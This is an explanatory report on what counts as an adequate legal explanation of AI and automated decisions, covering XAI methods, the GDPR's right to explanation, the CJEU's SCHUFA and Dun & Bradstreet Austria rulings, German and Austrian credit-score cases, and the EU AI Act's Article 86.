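# What counts as an adequate explanation of an AI model for legal and regulatory purposes

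## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and who needs one?

Banks, employers and public authorities use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Laws in the European Union and the United States give people some right to know why such a decision went against them, and give regulators some power to examine the systems. These laws mostly don't specify what an explanation must contain. Computer scientists have developed many methods, called explainable AI or XAI, whose outputs they also call explanations, but these outputs do not necessarily meet the legal requirements.

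Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) offer a workable definition in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*: an explanation is an answer to a question, asked or implied, that helps its intended audience understand something. They prefer this definition to others because it fits how lawyers use the word. The audience can be a legally defined category, such as the average customer, so the answer need not suit each recipient personally. But judging an answer still requires knowing the question and who is asking it.

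### From recorded facts to a decision

An automated decision starts with input variables, which are recorded facts about a person, such as income or missed payments. A model, meaning a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases, turns those facts into an output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. From these numbers, written as a list x, the model computes a score f(x), such as the probability that she will repay. The bank grants the loan if f(x) reaches a threshold t that it has set, and refuses it otherwise.

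*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that an algorithm produces a prediction, not a decision. The model produces the score, but somebody at the bank chose the threshold t, presumably by weighing the cost of bad loans against the profit on good ones. An applicant who scores just below t is refused as much because of that choice as because of the model.

In other systems a person makes the final decision. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, divides automated systems into those that replace human decisions and those that support them, though many fall in between. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system that blocks suspicious transactions by itself but lets an analyst override the block. It handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which roughly 0.08% are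 fraudulent, and has 200 milliseconds for each. It catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the transactions it flags are fraudulent. On those figures it would block around 1,100 legitimate payments a day, and the affected customers depend on an analyst noticing the mistake. If the model is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, its output may be text, such as a summary of a job application. There may then be no threshold, and a person reads the summary and acts on it.

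Several organisations can share this chain, and the law names their roles. Günther and colleagues summarise two of these roles under the EU AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally under its own authority. EU data protection law also defines a controller as the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. If a software firm sells a scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and normally also the controller of its applicants' data. The applicant is the affected person. She will naturally ask the bank for an answer, but the bank may not have one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that organisations in such a chain may not know how the system works outside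 their own part of it, because of poor communication or trade secrecy.

### Four things the word can mean

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant and she asks for an explanation. Four quite different documents could come back.

One explanation would describe how the system works in general: what types of data it uses, what the score is for, and how lenders act on it. Another would explain her own result, giving her score, the facts that went into it and the weight each carried. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) made this distinction in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, and added that the explanation a bank can give depends on timing. The bank can describe the system before it decides anything. It can normally explain a single result only afterwards, unless the model is so simple that applicants can work out their results in advance once the bank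 discloses it in full. The general description can also mislead a person about her own case. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, although credit history decided one application.

A third document would give the organisation's justification for using the rule. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that lawyers and computer scientists have confused justifying a rule with describing it. They borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule is easy to state, but nobody can sensibly explain why it works or whether it would be a fair basis for anything important. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the information needed to justify a rule often lies outside the model, in records of how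 its developers built it and which alternatives they rejected.

Górski goes further and argues that consumers need a legal justification above all, just as we assess a judge's decision by the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, not by which neurons fired in the judge's brain. The argument is persuasive about what makes a refusal legitimate, but less so as a reason to replace an explanation of the individual result. If the applicant's score fell because someone else's debt appeared in her file, a well-argued defence of the bank's lending policy would not reveal the mistake.

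The last document would contain evidence about behaviour across many cases. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) describes audits that search a system's outputs for signs of bias or error. An explanation of one refusal cannot replace such an audit. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) proposes that an explanation should at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that one could say whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan when the applicant belongs to a minority. That question concerns a population of applicants. The most demanding version of such evidence is a behavioural account, which describes what a model does across a whole class of inputs, including what it never does.

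In practice, an organisation can have one of these four without having the others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) reaches the same view with a somewhat different list, which includes an "institutional" explanation of who approved a judgment and who supervises it.

### Models that people can read, and models they cannot

How hard it is to account for a single result depends on the model. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to read its rule and recalculate its output. Take an invented rule for the loan applicant. Start at −3.4, add 0.04 for every thousand dollars of income, and add 0.1 for every thousand dollars in the account. Her total s is

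−3.4 + 2.0 + 0.4 = −1.0

and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts that into a repayment probability of about 27%. If the threshold is 50%, the bank refuses her. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and can also see that $14,000 in the account would have brought the total to zero and the probability to exactly 50%. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression, and Górski cites it as inherently understandable, given some expertise.

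Even models much simpler than neural networks can be hard to read. The fraud system above adds up the results of 250 decision trees, each a flowchart of yes-or-no questions up to six levels deep. A single tree is easy to follow, but together the trees use 87 input variables and can have 16,000 end points. Every payment's score combines 250 of those end points, one from each tree.

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple curve or cut-off to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The weights are not written by hand but set by training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit the past cases well. The applicant's income enters many units, where it is combined with her age and her balance, and the results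 are combined again at every later layer. Income therefore has no single weight of its own, like the 0.04 in the invented rule, and the effect of another thousand dollars can depend on everything else in her file. The provider of a large language model could print all of its billions of weights, and a computer could use them to reproduce any output, but the printout would not contain a rule that a person could follow.

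Selbst and Barocas call this condition inscrutability. They distinguish it from secrecy and lack of expertise, since even experts can fail to understand a fully disclosed model. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can run the model in their head. Four mathematical properties make this easier: linearity (the output changes at a steady rate), monotonicity (the output always moves in the same direction as an input rises), continuity (the output has no sudden jumps) and low dimensionality (the model has few variables). A neural network is usually neither linear nor monotonic, and it may have thousands of input variables.

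For models like this, organisations turn to a post-hoc explanation, one computed after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. It might divide the score among the input variables (an attribution) or state which changes would have reversed the result (a counterfactual explanation). Either way, it is a separate calculation that can be wrong about the model, so faithfulness is important. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually computed, even when, as Sovrano and colleagues stress, the model's behaviour is unfair. If a model marks people down for their postcode, an explanation that lists only income and savings is unfaithful because it omits the postcode, however reasonable it sounds. Unfaithfulness is hardly a problem with an interpretable model, provided that the organisation discloses the rule it really uses.

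The usual reason given for not using interpretable models everywhere is accuracy. Deeks reports that they tend to predict less well, but also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose team set out to build interpretable models that predict reoffending as accurately as uninterpretable ones. In consumer credit, lenders often seem able to choose either kind. Górski points to research in which banks favoured simpler models that were accurate enough, so a lender that cannot explain its model may well have had the option of using one it could explain.

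### Four audiences

A person affected by a decision wants to know, for example, whether it was fair and what to do differently next time, two of the questions in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018). She may want to contest the decision, which means showing that it was wrong so that the organisation reverses it. To do this, she must be able to check the facts and see how they affected the decision. She may also want recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a different decision in future. This requires a change that is within her power and will actually work. In either case, she needs an explanation in plain language. Górski describes studies in which even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of common explainable AI (XAI) methods, which marked the passages of a text that had mattered most to its classification.

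Professional users, such as loan officers and fraud analysts, must decide whether to rely on an AI system's output. They need to spot the cases in which the system is wrong, sometimes within minutes. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) adds that they must be able to give sound reasons for their final decisions, which is hard if they have only a number.

Courts may review decisions made with AI or use AI themselves. A judge reviewing a public agency's decision, Deeks explains, must decide whether the agency gave adequate reasons, including for its reliance on an algorithm. A judge who uses a score that predicts reoffending to help decide a sentence is the user of the system, and has to give reasons that will survive an appeal. In both roles, the court needs an explanation that exposes error and bias and that the people in the case can understand. Deeks expects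 the details to differ between criminal, civil and administrative law, and wants judges to work them out case by case.

Regulators look at systems more than at individuals. They must be able to reconstruct a past decision, compare a system's documentation with its conduct, and find patterns that no single complaint would show. For the fraud system, this requires logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A data protection authority that doubts an organisation's account can also require it to demonstrate how its system processes personal data (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018). A 2026 amendment to the AI Act (EUR-Lex) lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority where they need it for their work.

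Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends on its audience and purpose. A regulator's engineers might need the complete file of a model's weights to rerun a disputed decision, but that file would be useless to the applicant. She might need only a sentence saying that the bank counted a missed payment in March, if she can prove that she paid, though that sentence would be almost no help to the regulator in checking for discrimination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with the underlying point that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation for someone who cannot use it to contest or correct anything. Whatever the audience, even a short explanation that leaves out a great deal must give only reasons that played a part in the result.

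### The main laws

Five laws come up repeatedly in disputes about what people must be told:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 makes providers document high-risk systems and, in Article 86, gives some affected persons a right to an explanation from the deployer.
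- The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their data.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States entitles applicants whom a lender turns down to a statement of specific reasons.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act, also in the United States, requires a lender to notify people when it refuses them because of information in a credit report.

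## What must a person be told under EU data protection law?

The GDPR has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation in the European Union that handles information about people. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it gives people a right to have an automated decision explained, which lawyers had disagreed about for years. German and Austrian courts have since ruled on who can use the right and what a sufficient answer contains. Nearly all of these cases concern credit scores.

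### Four articles and a recital

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

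Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR set out what a controller must tell a person about the use of their data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit bureaus mostly do. Article 15 lets the person ask for information later. All three use the same wording for automated decisions. A controller that makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must disclose that fact, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 12 requires the controller to provide this information concisely and in plain language.

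None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, a numbered paragraph in the GDPR's preamble. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no rights by themselves. According to recital 71, the safeguards around an automated decision should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Its examples of such decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

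Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed a year later. They pointed out that the recital is not binding and that Article 22's list of safeguards omits explanation. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so they can only require a general description of how the system works. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and Wachter and colleagues concluded that it requires the same general description. On this reading, a bank would have to tell people that it scores them, and roughly how, but not why it turned a particular person down.

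The argument was weakest on Article 15, because people can use that article after a decision, when there is a result to explain. Article 22 also lets them contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing what produced it. The text alone could support either reading.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Before a court could settle the dispute for credit scoring, it had to determine whether a credit bureau makes any decision at all, since the bureau calculates the score but a bank decides on the loan.

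SCHUFA, the best-known German credit bureau, collects data on people's accounts, loans and missed payments and supplies scores to banks, shops and other businesses. According to the regional court in Bayreuth, LG Bayreuth (2025), a SCHUFA "base score" of 97% means that the person belongs to a group in which 97% of people meet their payment obligations. SCHUFA then adjusts the score up or down for the business customer's industry and the type of deal. Slides by Blasek (2025) give an example with a base score of 99.62% and separate industry scores of 9955 for banks and 9988 for online and mail-order shops.

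According to Blasek, people received a good deal of general information about such numbers and a rough idea of the method, such as the name "logistic regression", but did not find out which individual facts entered the calculation or how much weight each had. German courts had accepted this since 2014, when the Federal Court of Justice treated the algorithm and the weights as trade secrets.

If SCHUFA used logistic regression, the model was understandable, and people couldn't understand their scores because the company kept the weights secret. The case law that follows is therefore mostly about what a company must tell people about a model it could explain. It offers less guidance on neural networks that the company itself can't interpret.

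The first big case, C-634/21, began when a lender refused someone a loan based on their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the weights and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the applicant sued the commissioner. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is already an automated decision if the business that receives the score bases its own decision on it to a decisive degree (question reproduced by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer, 2024).

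On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Under the opposite ruling, the bank would have had to explain to the applicant logic that it did not know, while the credit bureau, which knew the logic, would have had no duty to explain it. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the ruling also brings such scoring under the general prohibition in Article 22, unless one of the narrow exceptions applies.

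The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly" or say who has to prove that it is met. German and Austrian courts spent the next three years dealing with these questions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a much smaller sum, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused to enter into or extend the contract with a woman known in the proceedings as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had concluded from an automated credit assessment that she could not be trusted to pay.

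CK asked the company for an explanation. The company gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". Neither piece of information fitted the refusal, so the explanation made it harder to understand.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic. The company went to court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it didn't have to disclose anything further. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it, and the ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing new. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused, saying the company had already disclosed enough. She then sued the city before the Vienna Administrative Court, which decided that it had to specify exactly what the company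 must hand over and appointed an expert to help.

The expert thought that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data about her that the company had processed to produce each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the specific value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the precise intervals within which different data receive the same value.

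Suppose the company gives everyone aged 30 to 39 the same 12 points for age. CK would learn from the third item that she got 12 points, and from the fourth that she would have got the same at any other age in that range. With all four items, she could redo the whole calculation. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had computed under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate.

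The Vienna court wanted her to be able to check the company's information because there were clear signs that it was untrue. The court reasoned that the right of access is meaningless if a controller can say anything and nobody can test it. It referred a long set of questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, including whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it.

### "Actually applied"

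The Court of Justice of the EU first considered the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean something like "useful", the Romanian means "relevant", and the German and English can refer to both how intelligible and how valuable the information is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then reasoned that, for automated decisions, the right to this information mainly exists to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

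The Court concluded from this, with recital 71 as support, that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced (paragraph 57). The ruling ended the older dispute and went against Wachter and colleagues on the most important point, since a general description of the system is no longer enough.

Paragraph 58 requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, so an account of a different calculation does not comply, however clear it is. In CK's case, the Court said that if the real profile differed from the one the company had shown her, the company had to explain both the difference and how it had arrived at the real profile.

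The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient by itself. The Court quoted official guidelines under which the controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria, but does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

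Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of its duty. This may be the most demanding part of the judgment for anyone who uses a neural network. A bank cannot refuse an explanation on the ground that its model is too complicated. If it can't give an intelligible and faithful account, its safe options seem to be using a simpler model or having a person make the decision.

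The next paragraph of the judgment is more generous to controllers. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the controller to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and software can search for such explanations automatically. But the Court said only that a national court "could" accept one, and it did not say that a single statement about one variable would be enough.

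A single variation might not be enough. Under the invented lending rule from the previous section, the applicant would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. A second bank might ignore income and refuse anyone with less than $14,000. Both banks could truthfully tell her that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan. But at the first bank, an income of $75,000 instead of $50,000 would also have been enough, since the extra $25,000 adds 25 × 0.04 = 1.0 to her total of −1.0, while at the second no income would make up for the low balance. The statement about her balance therefore doesn't tell her which procedure the bank actually applied. A national court that takes paragraph 58 seriously should probably ask for several variations, or for one variation together with a description of the main criteria.

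The judgment also supports only part of the expert's list. The opening words of Article 15 entitle CK to her own data, so that people can check whether the data held about them are correct. This includes any profile that the company generated about her and passed to the phone operator. She has no general claim to the formula. The Court did not rule separately on the values and intervals, but a good set of statements about variations would give her some of that information by showing where a different entry would have changed the outcome.

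The Court of Justice did not go as far on verification as the Vienna court had hoped. It required the explanation to be true but did not require that the person be able to prove it. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false will therefore usually need to turn to the data protection authority or a court, which can examine material that she cannot.

### What happens when the company pleads a trade secret

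Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet all three conditions. According to the GDPR's preamble, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a person being refused all information.

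Austria's data protection act excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

The Court also held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the competent data protection authority or court. That body then weighs the competing interests under the principle of proportionality and decides how much the affected person may see. The Court took this approach from an earlier case about evidence in civil trials, in which it had said that a judge may order full or partial disclosure to the other party.

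This takes the decision away from the company that profits from secrecy. It shouldn't harm the company much, since the authority's staff are under a duty of professional secrecy and the person isn't entitled to the complete algorithm. Most explanations that an ordinary reader could follow will be far less detailed than anything a competitor could copy.

The affected person is in a weaker position because she may have to argue for disclosure of a document she has not seen. The Vienna court foresaw this and asked whether she should then receive a guaranteed minimum of seven items, including the input data, the parameters, their influence on the rating, their origin, and the reason for her particular rating. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list and left the matter to case-by-case balancing. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour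 and the Court of Justice's judgment, which still left the Vienna court to decide what the company had to tell her.

### Germany: who must prove that the score mattered?

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, decided four cases against SCHUFA with almost identical reasoning (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). The decisions are the most detailed application of both European rulings so far.

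*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case, in which a man had received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. The letter contained a table of every score SCHUFA had sent its customers about him in the previous twelve months, each with a rating level, a probability that he would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. It also gave a base score of 20.22%. The probability varied between 2.13% and 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter contained no explanation for the variation.

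He sued for an explanation, but the regional court in Chemnitz dismissed that part of his claim. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the criteria that influenced the score most strongly, and to explain how informative the particular score was. SCHUFA then appealed and formally won, as the Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders against it and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

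The judges' reasoning is less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. They agreed that calculating a score is already a fully automated decision, even before SCHUFA sends the score to anyone. Some lower courts had resisted this view. In January 2026, for example, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) held that producing or transmitting a score is not enough, and that the automated decision must take direct legal effect without a third party first exercising its own judgment.

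The Dresden court had erred on the remaining condition, a significant effect on the person, by treating it as irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the claimant. The Federal Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation arises only if a third party relied decisively on the transmitted score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract.

In principle the claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, which would usually be hopeless because he cannot see how the bank made its decision. In a similar case before the OLG Nürnberg (2025), the claimant could only assert that SCHUFA's customers almost always turn down people with unfavourable scores. None of the three parties involved has all the information. The Federal Court of Justice therefore invoked the principle that rights under EU law must be enforceable in practice, and eased the claimant's burden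 of proof. As Pfitzer explains, the claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business, or a company connected with it, made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that.

The judges named six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg's, that had asked too much of claimants. They also rejected the argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

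The presumption does not help with the base score. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to businesses. If that is right, nobody can have refused a contract because of it, and the GDPR gives no right to have it explained. That would be an odd result, because this is the one score SCHUFA produces specially for consumers. The Dresden court must now decide whether SCHUFA's account is correct.

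### What SCHUFA would have to explain

If the Dresden court finds that a score was decisive, the 2023 letters were inadequate. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the types of data they covered: general data such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses; past payment defaults; credit activity in the last year; use of credit; length of credit history; and sometimes address data. The letters rated each type on a scale from "++" to minus signs and gave no further explanation.

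The Federal Court of Justice also expects SCHUFA to explain which criteria it used to arrive at each rating and how it weighs the data types against each other. SCHUFA must clear up obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for the same person, but it does not have to hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. These requirements follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* closely but are more concrete, because they tie the explanation to the categories the company itself uses.

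To take an invented example, an adequate letter might say that two unpaid bills in the past three years put the claimant in the lowest class for payment defaults, and that payment defaults count about twice as much as the length of his credit history. If one of those bills was not his, he would know that the mistake was worth pursuing. He couldn't learn that from a row of plus and minus signs, and he might not learn it from a page of coefficients either.

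SCHUFA objected that such explanations would reveal its protected method. The judges rejected this as a general objection, because even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected and a court or authority must balance the interests. This is a marked change from 2014, when the same court treated the weights as secret. SCHUFA can still argue in a particular case that a specific detail deserves protection, but it would have to submit that detail for assessment.

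The right does not cover everything the claimants wanted. According to Pfitzer, the judges found two phrases in the Dresden order too vague to enforce, namely the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and the "informative value" of the score. The claimants may reword their requests, but the GDPR gives them no right to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is. An affected person can learn how SCHUFA weighs his address history, but he depends on regulators and outside researchers to find out how well address history predicts who pays.

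The Dresden court must check whether an adverse decision followed each transmitted score. None of the four claimants has yet won an explanation. The ruling's practical effect will depend on how detailed an explanation the Dresden judges accept.

### Austria: a possible refusal is not enough

Four months earlier, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had taken a similar position on the need for an actual decision. In April 2021, a man asked a credit bureau for the data it held about him, and he later complained to the data protection authority that he had not received what he was entitled to. The authority found that the bureau had failed to give him the information on automated decisions that Article 15 requires.

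The bureau appealed. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up the man's score on 14 April 2019. It also found that such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and that a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. It concluded from this that the score was a decisive factor in how businesses treat their customers, and it upheld the order.

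The bureau argued that Article 15 could not apply just because the bureau might have contributed to some automated decision at some time. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and set the judgment aside. The lower court had described how companies generally use scores, but had not found that this company had refused this man anything. Article 15 entitles a person to information about a score that lay behind an actual decision, and the possibility of harm does not trigger that right.

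The two courts agree on the condition, but the German court makes it easier to prove. Under the German presumption, the Austrian claimant would have needed evidence that the mail-order company refused his preferred payment method around the time it looked up his score, but not evidence of why. The Austrian ruling contains no such presumption, though the court did not need one because the lower court had found no refusal.

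Ordinary records can therefore help affected people bring a claim. In Germany, a dated rejection email and the list of score enquiries that the credit bureau must supply on request may be enough to start one.

### A right that begins with a refusal

SCHUFA presented the October judgments as a success. Critics, who have long called its score a "black box" (ntv, *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, 2026), were ambivalent. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption that a score caused a rejection if the rejection came immediately after SCHUFA sent the score, and compares the two to lightning and thunder. In her view, the presumption stops the bank and SCHUFA from pointing to each other.

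She objects to the timing. People who want to know how SCHUFA assesses them have no right to a detailed explanation until they have been turned down for a loan or a flat. She argues that this reduces a right of self-determination to a way of limiting damage, and that citizens in a democracy should be able to question such systems before being excluded by them.

The judges' reading fits the purpose that the Court of Justice of the EU gave the right, which is to help people contest decisions, because a person can't contest a refusal before it happens. But the wording of the GDPR partly supports Hubrig. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give information about the logic of automated decisions when they obtain the data, normally before any refusal, and the Court of Justice has said that these duties form a whole with Article 15. All three articles require the information "at least" where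 Article 22 applies, so Article 22 cases are the minimum. Somebody who plans to apply for a mortgage next year has a good reason to find out now if an old address is lowering her score. At present she can demand a copy of her data and have errors in it corrected, but she may have to wait for a rejection to learn how much the address affects her score.

### A score that people can add up

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA launched a new score built from twelve criteria. Each criterion earns the person points, which add up to the score. People can look up their points and do the addition themselves. According to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, which draws on SCHUFA's own figures, more than 900,000 new users had registered with SCHUFA and its consumer service bonify by 20 April.

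This is close to what the Vienna expert had wanted for CK. It also shows that the Court of Justice's warning about formulas applies to some more than others, since an ordinary reader can follow a sum of twelve numbers. If an account more than ten years old earns 40 points (the figures are invented) and a customer with an account from 2009 sees that she got only 25, she knows which entry to challenge. SCHUFA made this much better explanation possible by choosing a simpler model. No company could offer the same for a model with hundreds of interacting variables, however much it was willing to disclose.

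Hubrig calls the criteria only supposedly transparent and the launch a public relations offensive. Recalculating a score confirms that the points add up, but not that SCHUFA was right to give a criterion as many points as it did. It also doesn't show where a particular bank draws the line between acceptance and refusal, or what else the bank took into account. SCHUFA is introducing the new score gradually, so people may still meet decisions based on older scores. The October judgments remain the relevant standard for those decisions.

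### New rules for scoring, and a proposal to amend the GDPR

The 2023 ruling made decisive credit scores automated decisions, so credit bureaus needed an exception to the prohibition in Article 22, and they complained of legal uncertainty. Germany has created an exception in a new section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. The Bundestag passed the section on 17 April 2026, along with the law that transposes the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, and the section took effect on 20 November.

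Six days later, Germany's data protection authorities published their joint view of § 37a in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026). In their view, the section creates an exception to the prohibition but is not a legal basis for processing personal data, which a bureau must still find in Article 6 of the GDPR. The authorities also want controllers to consider the reasoning behind the section's lists of restrictions on scoring, even when a score is not decisive and Article 22 does not apply. This partly meets Hubrig's concern, because limits on what data a bureau may use in a score can protect people before a refusal, though they don't give anyone an explanation.

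The exception leaves the right to an explanation in place. The German Federal Court of Justice held that a claim under Article 15 does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention and the right to contest the decision when it is based on contract or consent, but requires only "suitable measures" when a national law authorises it. People scored under section 37a therefore depend more heavily on the safeguards in German law.

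In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. They would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The German authorities were still applying the existing Article 22 in late November 2026.

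The rewording would leave the right to an explanation in place. It might lead to more automated decisions, and so to more people with a decision to ask about.

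## What do the EU AI Act and the consumer credit rules add?

A decision may not count as automated under the GDPR if a recruiter reads a computer-generated ranking before choosing whom to interview, or if a loan officer weighs a score against other information. In that case, the people turned down have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Two newer EU laws cover such decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to many kinds of decision, but will probably have almost no practical effect before December 2027. Member states have had to apply Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026, but it covers only loans.

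### Which decisions Article 86 covers

Article 86 gives the affected person a right against the deployer, such as the employer or the bank, not the company that built the system. The right applies when the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The article omits the word "solely", which restricts Article 22 of the GDPR, so a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain just by having a person sign off. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) concludes that the right could reach almost every decision that a high-risk system makes wholly or in part. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on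 the output, but that word isn't in the article either.

The system must also be a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, which concerns safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the electricity supply. These systems rarely make decisions about particular people.

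Credit scoring is on the list, but Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, notes that the annex leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. If the payment-fraud system described earlier blocked a legitimate payment, the customer would therefore have no right under Article 86. They would have to rely on the GDPR and show that the blocked payment affected them significantly.

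A provider can also conclude that a system used in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it only does narrow preparatory work. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it probably doesn't cover most tools that rank job applicants. Providers who use it must still register the system in a public EU database, but since July 2026 they no longer have to publish their reasons there. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies classify their systems correctly. If an employer tells an applicant that its system is exempt, she can't look up why, but national authorities can ask the provider for its assessment.

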